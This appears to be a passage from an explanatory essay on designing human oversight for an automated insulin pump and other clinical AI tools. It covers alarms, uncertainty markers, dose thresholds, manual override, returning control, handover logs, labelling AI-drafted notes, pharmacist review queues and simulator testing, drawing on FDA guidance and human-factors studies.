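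Silencing the alarm should not count as taking control. A nurse might silence it to think or to let the patient sleep, and then assume the pump is still adjusting the insulin. A separate button for taking over and a clear label showing whether the nurse or the pump is in control would prevent that misunderstanding.

### Whether an uncertainty marker would help

York's guidance also includes the "uncertainty marker", which appears when the pump switches dosing scales on a probability of only 70%.

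Similar signals have had disappointing results. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, half of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each piece of advice. They relied on it less when its confidence was lower, so they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and overall did no better than students without the labels. Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence estimates.

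Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study of pilots in which a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice. If nurses did the same with the marker, they would reverse every 70% switch, and seven in ten of those reversals would be wrong.

The marker would be more useful if it showed the source of the uncertainty. Without that, it would probably annoy the nurse more than it informed them. In other vehicle experiments, people sometimes benefited from learning what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. For the pump, "two of the last five readings are missing" would give the nurse something to check, unlike "70%".

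The 70% figure should also affect what the pump does. Suppose the new scale gives more insulin, and a wrong increase would do four times as much harm as a right one would do good. The expected harm of switching is then 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and the expected benefit is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the pump should wait for another reading or call the nurse. It should increase the insulin by itself only when the probability is above 80%. A switch to less insulin could be worthwhile at a much lower probability, because failing to switch would be the more dangerous mistake.

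### Manual override and giving control back

In York's example of a manual override, a patient needs insulin before anyone has prescribed it. The doctor gives the nurse a spoken order and promises to write the prescription later. The pump normally requires an electronic order, but the nurse can override this, and the system then reminds the doctor to complete the record. This lets the nurse treat the patient promptly and leaves the paperwork to the doctor, who is the one able to complete it.

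After a nurse takes over, the pump could switch off or remain in what York's guidance calls "hot standby", ready to take control back. On standby, it could keep calculating the rate it would give and show that beside the nurse's rate. This would help the nurse judge when the pump was working properly again, but it might also lead an unsure nurse to follow the pump's rate just when there was reason to doubt it. Hiding the pump's rate until the nurse is considering giving control back would avoid most of that risk.

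Returning control to an insulin pump can be dangerous if the pump has no record of what the nurse did. Suppose the nurse gives an extra dose by hand at 03:00 and turns automatic mode back on at 03:10. The patient's blood sugar is still high because the dose hasn't had its full effect, so the pump adds more insulin, and the patient gets too much. The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user for details of any treatment given while automatic mode was off. It also suggests that manufacturers consider limiting the total dose, including the part the body hasn't responded to yet.

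York's guidance requires hospitals to define when the AI may take over again, but leaves the criteria to them. For this pump, the criteria might be that a bedside blood test agrees with the sensor, the nurse has entered all manual doses, and two readings in a row have moved in the expected direction. The nurse should then turn automatic mode back on, because if the pump did so itself, the nurse might change the rate by hand without realising that the pump was also adjusting it.

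### Logs and AI-written work

FDA recommends that these devices log mode changes, clinicians' interventions and user entries so that investigators can find out why a patient came to harm. York's guidance also suggests using a log to support the handover, but a full log would be too long for that. It could run to dozens of entries a shift, and the nurse who arrives at 02:33 mainly needs to know about the two rate increases. The display should show a short summary and keep the full log for later.

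AI that drafts notes needs something similar. A label saying that AI helped write a note is of little use once nearly every note has one. Marking the passages that no clinician has changed would be more informative, because the next doctor would know which statements to confirm with the patient. Some of those passages may already have been checked, though, since a careful reader leaves correct sentences unchanged.

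When an AI renews prescriptions, a review queue could direct a pharmacist's attention to the requests most likely to need it. Suppose there are 200 requests a day, and in 30 of them the patient has a new drug, a new diagnosis or a changed kidney test. At three minutes each, full reviews of all 200 would take ten hours. Full reviews of the 30 and a 20-second look at each of the others would take about two and a half hours. The queue should sort requests by facts in the patient's record rather than by the AI's confidence. The pharmacist should also fully review a random sample of the other 170 to find out what the quick look misses.

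### Which designs have been tested

Researchers have tested transparent displays and confidence labels in simulations, mostly outside healthcare and often with students. They have studied the intensive-care display through interviews about a prototype. York's handover procedure and uncertainty marker are proposals, as are the schedule, the rules for returning control and the review queue described above.

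Researchers could test the handover fairly safely in a simulator. FDA describes connecting a real device to a computer model of a patient. With this setup, researchers could introduce a loose line, a faulty sensor or a steroid effect while a nurse was also looking after someone else. They could compare displays and alarm times by how soon the nurse arrived, whether she or he found the right cause, and what happened to the simulated blood sugar over the next hour. They should also include cases where the pump was working well, because a display that prompted nurses to take over needlessly could also do harm.

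The FDA says that if a manufacturer's instructions rely on users to recognise a danger and step in, testing should show that this is an adequate safeguard. It adds that simulation may not be enough, because some errors appear only when people use a device in real care. Nurses in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they will probably respond faster than nurses whose pumps have worked without fault for months.
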